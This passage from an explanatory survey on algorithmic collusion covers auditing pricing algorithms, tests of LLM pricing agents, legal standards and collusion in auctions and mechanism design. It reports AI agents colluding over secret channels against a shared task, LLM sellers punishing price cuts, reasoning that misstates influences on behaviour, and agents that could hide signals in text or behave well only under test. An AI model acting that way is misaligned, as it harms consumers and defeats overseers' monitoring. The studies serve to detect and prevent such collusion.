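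Colluding sellers can most easily pass the test by appearing to have higher costs. With the same demand, two sellers that charge 1.92 and have a true cost of 1 look exactly like competitive sellers with a cost of about 1.53. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers with supracompetitive prices failed when the auditor knew their cost fairly precisely, but could pass when the range of plausible costs extended far above their true cost. The test is therefore much stronger where an authority can check costs, for example from the wholesale price of a branded product.

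Sellers that price badly without colluding also fail the test. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has no sound business reason to use a poor one. Their argument is persuasive for a rule that requires firms to use sound software, but less so if a failed test is supposed to prove collusion.

The test also needs a great deal of data. Suppose a program has 15 possible prices and charges each at least 1% of the time. Hartline and colleagues' formula for 95% confidence then requires about 17 billion rounds to reduce the margin of error to 5% of the highest price. At one price a minute, that would take about 32,000 years. The formula covers the worst case, and real data may need far fewer rounds, but Hartline and colleagues still consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. Trying every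 price is also costly. A seller that adds these experiments to an existing program would choose its price at random in 15% of rounds. Trying each price only 0.1% of the time reduces this to 1.5% but requires about 100 times as much data.

The refined version of the test drops this requirement. For prices the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the records, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. Because sales don't rise when a price does, sales at an untried price can't exceed those at the next lower price the seller did try. If a seller has charged only a high price, its records give no such limit for lower prices, so the auditor must allow that a price cut might have been very profitable.

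### Forcing an agent to cheat

Past prices can't show whether a seller would punish a price cut if no one has cut prices. If the seller is a simple program, an auditor can test what price it would set in every situation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) maps the results. In its smallest example, two programs each choose among three prices based only on the last round's prices, so there are nine possible price pairs. The map has an arrow from each pair to the pair the programs would choose next.

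In a competitive example, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair with two low prices. In a collusive example, seven arrows lead to the low-price pair, and from there one arrow leads back to the high-price pair, where the programs stay. The low-price pair serves as a punishment, after which the programs return to cooperation. The auditor can recognize this pattern without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

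Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the idea on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 possible prices. Three measures of the map's shape had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the collusion index, so each accounts for roughly a third to just under half of the variation in the index. That may be enough to choose which sellers to investigate, but not to convict them. The method also misses sellers that would punish a price cut forever. In the three-price game, it classifies 28 of the 101 possible equilibria as competitive, but 27 of those contain a high price protected by permanent punishment.

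A language model can face far too many situations for such a map. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, instead copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes. They force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, then let both markets continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the researchers make one charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the copy's next period but still charges 1.81 in the original market, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1.0 per unit of the cut.

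Language models answer partly at random, so Tran and Yu gave both markets the same random draws. When they copied markets without forcing a price cut, models running on the researchers' own computers gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of calls. Models accessed through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23% to 45%. The mismatches made the results noisier but did not bias them.

Even a seller that maximizes only current profit lowers its price when its rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the rival's cut in this game, so following a price cut isn't necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response above that level, and also check whether the forced cut paid off over the next several periods.

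The researchers added several controls. Some agents could not sensibly collude, because they had no rival or were told that only the current period counted. Others were told to punish, to check that the method would detect punishment. The researchers also multiplied all monetary amounts in the market by ten, which should leave a genuine equilibrium unchanged in relative terms but exposes agents that follow a fixed rule. For example, one agent always charged half a unit more than its cost. With a cost of 1, it charged 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47. With a cost of 10, it charged 10.50, well below the competitive price of 14.70.

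The table shows the main results for pricing agents. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for profit over many simulated sessions. The Qwen3-0.6B rows show one training run of each kind.

| Agent | Collusion index | Response per unit of a rival's cut | Did a cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with copies of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
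| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b, instructions only | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |

The two trained models with an index of 0.96 show best why prices alone aren't enough. When Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every period and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In one pair, neither seller responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. This model had trained against a rival that always copied its last price. It had learned that cutting its own price was unprofitable, but it had never learned to respond to a rival's cut. In the other pair, each seller matched the cut in full, so the seller that made it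 lost money. No analysis of the prices the two pairs ordinarily charged could distinguish them.

Even the second pair's enforcement was weak. The pair charged slightly more than the monopoly price, so a small price cut raised profit even when the rival matched it. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable, but cuts of 20% were not. Tran and Yu trained nine versions against the cheating rival, varying only the random starting conditions. A 10% cut reliably lost money in four of them, though only narrowly in two. With so few runs, the true share of versions in which it reliably loses money could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

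Of the nine models that received only instructions, GPT-5.2 was the only one that responded strongly enough to count as punishing. Even so, its prices were cartel-like in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The controls also weaken earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had treated a link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu found the same kind of link for gpt-oss-20b when it was instructed to ignore the future and so had no reason to punish.

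A high index without enforcement also appeared in a market where traders with private information profit by limiting their orders to avoid moving the price. Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one of them to trade more aggressively, the other never reacted and the deviation was profitable. The traders had merely stopped placing aggressive orders after some unlucky early results.

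Forced deviation provides the most direct evidence of a cartel in the strict sense, but a one-period test would miss a seller that punishes only long or repeated price cuts. The test can also make a cartel look stronger than it is, as it did for the frozen Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied. The table's conclusion about Q-learning is therefore open to the same doubt.

The auditor also needs a market that can be copied, which in practice means a simulation. Hartline and colleagues object that a simulation can cover only a small share of the situations a program will meet in use, and that a program might behave well only during tests, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their regret test avoids both problems because it uses records from actual sales.

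### What agents write

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor could search that reasoning for plans to collude. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in the two-seller game and eight of them in a version with three sellers. For each model, they compared the influences it mentioned, such as a rival's price, with the influences they could detect in the prices it set. They also checked whether its behavior matched its stated intention to compete or cooperate.

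A model's collusion index was not clearly related to how accurately it described the influences on its behavior. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest index, 0.98, and one of the lowest accuracy scores, 0.68 out of 1. GPT-5 had an index of 0.56 and the highest accuracy score, 0.94. An authority that investigated only models with low accuracy scores would have overlooked GPT-5. But nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

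Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning can't be the only safeguard, though their results show that it can work. When the Claude models wrote that they intended to cooperate, they generally did, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the text alone. Mistral 7B would be harder to catch this way, because its prices were slightly collusive, with an index of 0.18, but its reasoning contained no cooperative language.

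Some of the measures are also rough. Lee and Park count a price as cooperative only if it is clearly above the rival's previous price, so two sellers that both charged the monopoly price in every round would count as neutral. Their method for detecting influences relies on price changes, so it could miss the influence of a rival whose steady price keeps a seller's own price steady.

Agents may also write about collusion that never happens. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that share a task, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. All the agents could use a public channel, and the researchers gave some of them a secret one. Collusion here means that a few agents pursue their own goal at the expense of the shared task, which doesn't require threats.

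The researchers measured collusion in both the agents' messages and their actions. A second language model scored the messages for signs of collusion. To assess the actions, the researchers calculated how far the group's result fell short of the best result for the shared task, and how much the coalition gained. The measures often disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for cases in which agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose actions that did not carry out the plan. The agents may have coordinated badly or had no suitable action available.

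Poor results alone don't prove collusion either, because agents can fail at a shared task through incompetence. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the group's performance with its own performance under normal operation. Messages can be just as hard to interpret. In one example, an agent with no instruction to collude uses the secret channel to divide up jobs with a partner and avoid duplicate work. A manager might welcome the same message on the public channel.

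Tran and Yu also found that models' statements did not always match their actions. When they let small trading models send one message per period, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another and none responded to a forced deviation. Among the pricing models, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never started one. Auditors can use such statements to decide which agents to test, but not as proof of what those agents would do. The absence of visible messages does not rule out collusion, because agents can coordinate through prices alone or hide signals in ordinary text.

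### The legal requirement of an agreement

Evidence that would convince an economist may not show that anyone broke the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts have become stricter about what counts as an agreement. Hartline and colleagues cite a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Judges may infer a secret agreement from similar prices only if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions. They are cautious partly because they lack a workable remedy. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

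A forced-deviation audit could therefore show that two programs punish each other's price cuts without establishing a violation. Harrington has proposed that lawmakers prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm. Hartline and colleagues instead propose requiring every pricing algorithm to pass their regret test. Failing the test would itself be a violation, so nobody would have to prove an agreement.

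The main American measures on pricing algorithms are narrower and mostly concern software or data that competitors share. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Hartline and colleagues, the case relied on the claim that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competitors' nonpublic data to set current rents and require any nonpublic data used to train RealPage's models to be at least 12 months old.

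California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms" in all industries. These are algorithms that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs only have to plausibly allege an agreement and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

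New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to companies whose software collects and analyzes information from several landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms, and to landlords who follow those recommendations. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it unconstitutionally restricts speech.

European Union law also requires some form of contact between firms, but defines it more broadly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that if an agency knew of the message and did not distance itself from it, courts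 could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for an algorithm under its control, much as it is for an employee.

On this view, messages such as those in Anthropic's experiment, in which agents agreed on price floors, could plausibly count as contact between the firms that run the agents. But when two firms use separate agents that only watch public prices, European law allows each firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, and the American measures do not clearly apply, because the agents share neither software nor private data. Most of the experiments with pricing agents have found high prices in this situation.

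## Which auction guarantees fail when bidders coordinate, and by how much?

We can often calculate how much collusion costs a seller. In the earlier second-price example with values 10, 8 and 5, collusion between the top two bidders cut the price from 8 to 5. If the bidders with values 10 and 5 collude instead, the price stays at 8, and if the bidders with values 8 and 5 collude, they still lose. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) makes the general point that a ring (a group of colluding bidders) gains only when it includes the two bidders with the highest values.

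### How a ring divides its gain

Ring members don't know one another's values, and each might lie to get a larger share. Graham and Marshall describe a scheme that solves this problem with Vickrey's rule. An outside organizer pays every member a fixed sum before the auction. Members then report their values privately to the organizer. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the auction, and the others bid zero. If that member wins and pays the auctioneer less than the second-highest report in the ring, it pays the organizer the difference.

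In the example, the member with value 10 wins at a price of 5 and gives the organizer 3. It spends 8 in total, the same as in an honest auction, so it has no more reason to lie to the ring than to lie in an ordinary second-price auction. The organizer sets the advance payments to match these receipts on average. The scheme redirects part of the price from the seller to the ring.

How much the seller loses depends heavily on how many bidders stay outside. Suppose ten bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the seller sets no minimum price. The average price then works out as follows:

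| Ring members, out of 10 bidders | Average price | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.18 | – |
| 2 | 8.16 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 7.88 | 4% |
| 8 | 6.48 | 21% |
| 9 | 4.91 | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

Two colluding bidders out of ten rarely hold the two highest values, so they seldom gain. Graham and Marshall prove that each member's expected gain rises with the size of the bidding ring, which gives members a reason to recruit everyone. They also report that a retired auctioneer said he had never attended an auction without a ring in 40 years.

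A seller who knows about the ring can limit the damage by setting a minimum price, and the best minimum rises as the ring grows. If all ten bidders are in the ring, the best minimum is about 7.87. The seller then receives 7.15 on average instead of nothing, but fails to sell the object about one time in eleven. Rings try to hide so that the seller won't raise the minimum, and their members sometimes pretend to compete with each other.

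### Who can profit by breaking the deal

A member of a bidding ring in a second-price auction gains nothing by cheating. Suppose a bidder who values the object at 8 has promised to bid zero but bids 9 instead. Its partner still wins with a bid of 10 but now pays 9, which hurts the partner and doesn't help the cheater. To win, the cheater would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for an object it values at 8.

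In a first-price auction, a ring member can profit by cheating. If the three bidders know one another's values, competition forces the bidder with value 10 to pay about 8. Forming a ring with the bidder whose value is 8 helps only if the winner can bid less than 8, say 5.10. But the partner can then bid 5.20 and gain 2.80. In general, if the chosen winner bids *b*, it saves 8 − *b*, and its partner can gain almost 8 − *b* by bidding slightly more. A bribe large enough to keep the partner from cheating would use up almost all of the saving.

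*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays its own bid. It suggests that this may help explain why sellers so often use the sealed format. *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) finds that the sealed second-price format makes collusion much easier, even if the ring picks a winner that doesn't have the highest value. In the example, the ring could choose the bidder with value 8 and have it bid 12. That bidder would still pay only 5, and its partner would have to pay 12 to win the object instead.

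The advantage of first-price over second-price auctions in resisting collusion depends on how much control the ring has over its members. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) distinguishes a ring that can only recommend bids from one that submits them on its members' behalf. A ring that submits the bids can eliminate all competition among its members in both kinds of auction, but a ring that only recommends them can do so only in a second-price auction. Software makes it easy to set up a ring that submits bids, because several owners can hand their bidding to one program.

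In a first-price auction, a ring that can only recommend bids must have several members bid close together. The chosen winner has to bid high enough that the others don't want to outbid it, and it will keep its bid that high only if another bid lies just below. Marshall and Marx suggest using clusters of close bids as a test for collusion. The Japanese bids that Chassang and colleagues studied had a gap beside the winning bid instead. The two findings are compatible if the firms in Japan had other ways to discipline one another, such as future contracts, but an investigator can't treat either pattern as the only sign of a ring.

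Even in a single first-price auction, a bidding ring can work without outsiders knowing it exists. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* (Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues) constructs a scheme in which members join willingly and report their values honestly, and the highest-value bidder still wins. Outsiders also gain, at the seller's expense. But a member can disrupt the scheme by placing an extra bid under a false name, and the researchers accept the conventional view that collusion is more complex and easier to break up in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

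### Losing bidders who win together

A ring like Graham and Marshall's lowers the seller's revenue in a single-object auction, but the object still goes to the bidder who values it most. When several objects are for sale, colluders can also keep them from going to the bidders who value them most.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several objects. Bidders report what each combination of objects is worth to them. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner the amount by which its participation lowers the other bidders' total reported value. With one object, this charge is the second-highest bid. As in the second-price auction, reporting the truth is a dominant strategy for a bidder acting alone.

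Suppose two objects are for sale. A large bidder values the pair at 2 and has no use for a single object. Two small bidders want one object each and value it at 0.5.

| | All bids honest | One small bidder bids 2 | Both small bidders bid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Large bidder | Small bidders | Small bidders |
| Payments | 1 | 1.5 from the liar, 0 from the other | 0 and 0 |
| Seller's revenue | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
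| Total value to the winners | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When everyone bids honestly, the large bidder pays 1 because the small bidders would otherwise have received objects worth 0.5 each. If the small bidders bid 2 each, their bids total 4 and they win the objects. The first small bidder then pays nothing, because the others could have had a total reported value of 2 without it, and the other small bidder gets a reported 2 with it present. The second small bidder pays nothing for the same reason.

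The middle column shows why this is consistent with the guarantee of truthfulness. A small bidder that lies alone pays 1.5 for an object worth 0.5, and the lie is profitable only if its partner tells the same lie.

This coalition is also easier to sustain than most. The partners don't need side payments, because each gains 0.5 from the auction itself. Neither can gain by breaking the deal, because a small bidder that returned to an honest bid of 0.5 would still win and pay nothing. Its partner would then owe 1.5, however, so each must trust the other to keep to the deal. The large bidder can't respond profitably, because outbidding the pair would cost it 4.

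Collusion can reduce the total value by an arbitrarily large factor. If the pair were worth 200 to the large bidder, the small bidders could each bid 200, still pay nothing, and reduce the total value from 200 to 1.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) lists four weaknesses of VCG: collusion by losing bidders, low or zero revenue, revenue that can fall when bidders join or bid more, and manipulation by one bidder using several names. The paper traces all four to whether bidders treat the objects as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one object never makes a bidder want less of another. The large bidder in the example violates this condition because it has no use for one object without the other.

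### Learning programs reverse the ranking

The case for first-price auctions concerns whether bidders who have already agreed to collude will keep their agreement. Programs that learn separately would instead have to arrive at low bids without an agreement.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022), two Q-learning programs bid against each other a million times in either a first-price or a second-price auction. Each object was worth 1 to both, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program kept no record of earlier rounds, only one estimate for each of the 19 possible bids. The one-shot Nash equilibrium in either format is for both to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 runs, the second-price auction brought in 0.95 per object and the first-price auction only 0.24.

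The usual theory of repeated games would not predict this. Two patient bidders who threaten to return to competition can sustain the lowest bids in either format with a discount factor of about 0.5. If they take turns winning instead, they need a discount factor of about 0.62 in a first-price auction but almost no patience in a second-price auction. The second-price format gives them the same advantage it gives a bidding ring, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 without paying more, and its rival then gains nothing by interfering.

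Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations. Bids also stayed competitive when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids that was mostly the lower one. That rule has no dominant strategy, so competitive bidding did not depend on the programs finding one, as they could in the second-price auction. When both programs started at 0.40, the second-price bidders moved to higher bids, while the first-price bidders went on colluding. The second-price bidders were therefore not competitive merely because they had never come across low bids.

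The best-supported explanation is that the programs drift back to low bids after one outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction for an item worth 1 to each. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per round on average. One then tries 0.35, wins every round and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it starts trying other bids and may eventually settle on 0.35 too. Both now earn only 0.325 on average. Each still has a higher estimate of what 0.30 earns, from when both were bidding it, so they drift back to 0.30 and the cycle starts again.

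In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid, so a program that values the item at 1 and outbids a rival at 0.30 earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It gains nothing by lowering its bid toward 0.35, so the next time the two programs bid the same amount, that amount tends to be higher. If one program lowers its bid from 0.95, the other gains nothing by following, since it already pays the lower price.

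Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza had worked out the theory behind this account, using a continuous-time approximation of how the programs learn. They call the mechanism coupling. Each program's data on a bid comes mostly from rounds in which its rival made the same bid. The programs therefore compare "both bid 0.30" with "both bid 0.35", although a program choosing only its own bid should compare 0.30 with 0.35 against the same rival bid. Neither program threatens the other or models it in its estimates. Their learning is linked because a change in one program's bid upsets the other's estimates and sets off a new search.

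This suggests a remedy, which Banchio and Skrzypacz tested by showing each program its rival's bid after every round. A program could then calculate what each of the 19 possible bids would have earned and update every estimate at once. When the rival moved to 0.35, the estimate for 0.30 fell sharply, because that bid would have lost. Bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google similarly began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019.

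Whether the remedy works depends on how the programs use the disclosed information. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that remember past bids might use it to coordinate, for instance by taking turns. Stigler pointed out the same risk with publicly opened bids.

### Do other programs do the same?

The low bids in first-price auctions depend on how the programs are set up. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the original result and then changed the settings. In the original, every estimate started at 100, more than a bidder could ever earn, so that the programs would try everything. When the estimates started at zero and the programs kept experimenting at a constant rate, both programs reached the Nash equilibrium. Bids also rose when the programs gave future rewards much less weight, when the two programs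 used different settings, and when more bidders took part.

Bichler and colleagues also tried other learning algorithms. Exp3 chooses each bid with a probability that grows with the bid's estimated past profit, and it has vanishing regret. Two Exp3 bidders quickly reached equilibrium, and a Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder reached it more slowly. Most other combinations also ended near equilibrium. The exceptions were certain Q-learners paired with either UCB or a simple rule that usually makes the best-looking bid and sometimes a random one. UCB also kept prices high in Bichler's later pricing experiments.

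The first experiments also gave every object the same value, which makes it easier for two programs to settle into a repeated pattern. When Bichler and colleagues drew new values each round for three Exp3 bidders, the bidders learned the equilibrium strategies over ten million rounds. On this evidence, collusion in first-price auctions is a hazard when bidders use the same kind of Q-learning with the same settings, but not a general property of learning programs. Advertisers that buy their bidding software from one supplier could still meet those conditions.

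Revenue in a first-price auction may also be low for reasons unrelated to collusion. Some advertising exchanges reported large losses after switching formats, and bidders' objectives might explain some or all of the drop. Bichler and colleagues point out that bidding firms often maximize the return on each dollar spent instead of total profit. With two bidders, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a minimum price of 0.05, their equilibrium formulas imply that a bidder with a value of 0.80 bids about 0.40 to maximize profit but only about 0.21 to maximize return. In a second-price auction it would bid 0.80 in either case.

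### When learning programs can pay one another

Both rankings arise because a winner's payment in a second-price auction doesn't depend on its own bid. In a ring, the chosen winner can therefore bid high enough to deter cheating without paying more. Programs that learn separately have no reason to bring high bids back down. If those programs can also pay each other, the second-price auction loses its advantage.

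*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies auctions in which each owner has a program that bids, and decides at the start how much that program will pay each rival after every round, depending on the bids. The programs then learn to bid with any no-regret algorithm, counting these payments as part of their profit. Theorem 4.1 shows that in a second-price auction where the top two values differ, at least one owner gains by using payments. It also shows that the owners have an approximate equilibrium in which the seller's revenue falls to zero.

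The proof constructs such an equilibrium. Suppose the owners' values are 10, 8 and 5. The owner with value 10 instructs its program to pay 0.05 to each rival that bids zero, provided the program itself bids exactly 10. If the program bids anything else, it must pay the rivals a huge sum, say 70 in total.

The huge payment is a penalty that the owner imposes on itself for any bid other than 10, so the program learns to bid 10 every time. A rival can then win only by paying more than the object is worth to it. A losing rival earns 0.05 if it bids zero and nothing if it bids more, so both rivals learn to bid zero. The program with value 10 wins for free, and its owner keeps 9.90 per round, compared with 2 in an honest auction. The program pays the penalty only by accident while it is learning.

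The other owners can't profitably bribe the winner to bid less. To make a lower bid attractive, one of them would have to offset most of the 70 penalty, which would cost at least 60 a round. It would get back 35 as its share of the penalty and at most 8 from the object, so it would lose at least 17. A smaller penalty might not deter such bribes.

The theorem shows only that full collusion is possible. It assumes that the owners know one another's values and keep their payment rules fixed long enough for the programs to learn, and that a program would actually pay the penalty. A smart contract could make that penalty credible. But the rivals' programs don't have to understand the scheme or agree to it, because in the example they respond to a payment of 0.05 as they would to any other profit.

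First-price auctions are vulnerable too, though revenue does not fall to zero. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that owners again prefer to use payments when their programs run common no-regret algorithms that rarely choose bids with poor past results. With two bidders, every equilibrium leaves both better off and the seller worse off. If the values are 10 and 8, the most profitable simple rule for the stronger bidder is to pay the weaker one 4 whenever it bids zero. If the weaker bidder always bid zero, the stronger one would cut its own bid so far that the weaker one could win cheaply, so both end up mixing bids between 0 and 4. By their formulas, the stronger bidder earns 3.6 per round instead of 2, the weaker one earns 4 instead of nothing, and the seller's revenue falls from about 8 to about 1.8.

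Even when learning bidders don't pay each other, a second-price auction can earn the seller less from them than from truthful bidders. Kolumbus and colleagues cite earlier work in which no-regret bidders did not settle on truthful bids. If a bidder with value 10 always bids above 8, a bidder with value 8 loses whether it bids 8 or 3, so it has no reason to learn to bid 8. In the experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz, the programs had equal values, so a losing program could always profit by bidding higher. Their figure of 0.95 therefore probably overstates how well second-price auctions do when learners have different values.

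### Why bounds on lost welfare survive learning but not coalitions

Learning programs often make correlated bids because they respond to the same history. Some bounds on lost welfare cover such programs even so, because the proofs use only each bidder's own regret. The proof for the first-price auction is particularly short. Let *v* be the highest value, and let *p* be the winning bid in a given round. If the bidder with value *v* had always bid *v*/2, it would have won and earned *v*/2 in any round where *p* was below *v*/2, and lost nothing in any other round. It would therefore have earned at least *v*/2 − *p* in each round.

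If the bidder has no regret, its actual profit is on average at least as large:

average profit ≥ *v*/2 − average *p*.

The seller receives *p*, and the other bidders don't lose money on average, since otherwise they would regret not bidding zero. Adding everyone's gains gives a total of at least *v*/2. Comparing the bidder's profit with that of a suitable lottery over fixed bids, instead of the single bid *v*/2, improves the bound to (1 − 1/*e*)*v*, or about 63% of the best possible total. The proof does not require the bids to be independent.

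A second-price auction needs a further assumption, that no bidder bids above its own value. Otherwise, a bidder with value 5 could bid 11 while a bidder with value 10 bids zero. Neither could gain by changing its bid, so the bidder with the lower value would keep winning.

A welfare bound doesn't protect the seller's revenue. Suppose two bidders value an object at 1 and always submit the same random bid, with the auctioneer breaking the tie by a coin toss. Let the chance that the bid is at or below any level *b* be 0.37/(1 − *b*), up to a maximum bid of 0.63. Each bidder earns 0.37 on average. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid *b* would earn 1 − *b* with probability 0.37/(1 − *b*), which also averages 0.37, so neither has any regret. No welfare is lost because both value the object equally, but the seller receives only 0.26 on average. This example reverses the roles of buyers and sellers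 in the pricing game that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues analyzed, in which two sellers together earned 0.74 of the monopoly profit.

It is unclear how separate learners would find this arrangement. Kolumbus and colleagues write that researchers had known of such equilibria for nearly a decade without describing a natural process that reaches them. Payments between bidders offer a partial explanation. If one of two equal bidders pays the other 0.37 for bidding zero, each program's bids follow this same distribution.

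The 63% welfare bound doesn't apply to coalitions, because their members knowingly pass up profitable bids. Leyton-Brown and colleagues describe McAfee and McMillan's "weak" cartel, whose members can't make side payments. They all bid the minimum price and let the auctioneer pick a winner at random. With ten bidders, values drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 and a minimum price of zero, honest bidding gives the object to the bidder with the highest value, which averages 9.09. The cartel's random winner has an average value of 5, which is 55% of that and below the 63% bound.

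Every bidder expects to do at least as well under this cartel as under competition. With the largest possible value scaled to 1, a bidder with value *v* expects to gain *v*/10 from the cartel and *v*¹⁰/10 from competition. Yet each bidder could win the object for certain by bidding a cent more than the others, and a no-regret program would learn to do so. Cartel members refrain because they expect to be punished later, and the proof does not account for that expectation.

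### Advertisers that share a bidding agency

Companies often hire agencies to bid for search advertisements, and one agency may represent several competitors. Such an agency resembles the ring that submits its members' bids, which Marshall and Marx found could suppress competition in both auction formats. The agency can lower one client's bid directly, without threats, when that bid would only raise the price for another client.

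The main field evidence comes from Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti's *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), which analyzed nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They used agency mergers, which can bring advertisers from separate agencies under the same one, to separate the effect of sharing an agency from other changes in demand. They estimated that the average increase in concentration caused by mergers reduced the platform's revenue by about 11%. Larger agencies also pool data and automate more of their bidding, so some of the drop may come from better bidding for each client rather than coordination among clients.

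## Can a mechanism be proof against coalitions, and what does that cost?

Truthfulness requires a mechanism to withstand lies by one participant, and a designer can also require it to withstand lies by a group. How much the designer must give up to achieve this depends mainly on whether coalition members can pay one another.

### Degrees of protection

The weakest common standard, weak group-strategyproofness, rules out only joint misreports from which every coalition member gains. A second-price auction for one object meets this standard because only the winner can gain, so a coalition of two or more can never make all its members better off. The two-object auction in the previous section fails even this standard, because both small bidders gain when both lie.

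Full group-strategyproofness also rules out misreports that help some members and leave the others no worse off, such as a losing bidder's bid of zero in a second-price auction. *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* (Pountourakis and Vidali, 2018) points out that a designer who wants this property must expect participants with nothing at stake to lie to help others. Rules for breaking ties therefore matter much more than in ordinary truthful mechanisms.

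Neither standard accounts for side payments. Suppose a service costs 12 to provide, however many people use it. The provider charges two people 6 each if both will pay, and otherwise offers it to one of them for 12. If they value the service at 10 and 5, neither gets it. If the second person claims to value it at 6, both get it, and the first gains 4 while the second loses 1. The mechanism is group-strategyproof because the liar loses, but if the first person pays the second 2, both end up better off.

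*Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) defines a stronger standard, *t*-truthfulness, for coalitions whose members can make side payments. A mechanism is *t*-truthful if no coalition of up to *t* members can raise its total gain by misreporting. The standard uses the total because members can divide it among themselves. Ordinary truthfulness is the case *t* = 1.

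A rule that withstands bribes between two people can still fail against a coalition of three. Suppose five people choose a room temperature by taking the median of their preferred temperatures, which are 18, 18, 20, 22 and 22 degrees. Each loses 1 for every degree between the result and their preference. *Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) gives this kind of voting as an example of a rule that withstands bribes from one person to another. Someone who prefers 18 would gain 2 if the result fell from 20 to 18, but the person who prefers 20 would lose 2, so no bribe benefits both. The two people who prefer 18 would gain 4 together, however, so they could pay the person who prefers 20 more than 2 to report 18 and still come out ahead.

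Full collusion-proofness covers coalitions of any size whose members can exchange goods as well as money. Suppose a seller offers a product to one buyer at 4 and to another at 9, and the buyers value it at 3 and 8 respectively. Neither buys. But the first could buy it for 4 and pass it to the second, for a joint gain of 4. Fixed personal prices are therefore not fully collusion-proof if buyers can resell, although they are *t*-truthful for every *t*, because the definition of *t*-truthfulness counts only what a product is worth to the member who receives it from the seller.

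A designer can also accept some collusion and limit its size and profit. For a coalition *C*, write *v*_C for its members' true values, *b*_C for any joint report they might make, and *b*_−C for everyone else's reports. The requirement is that

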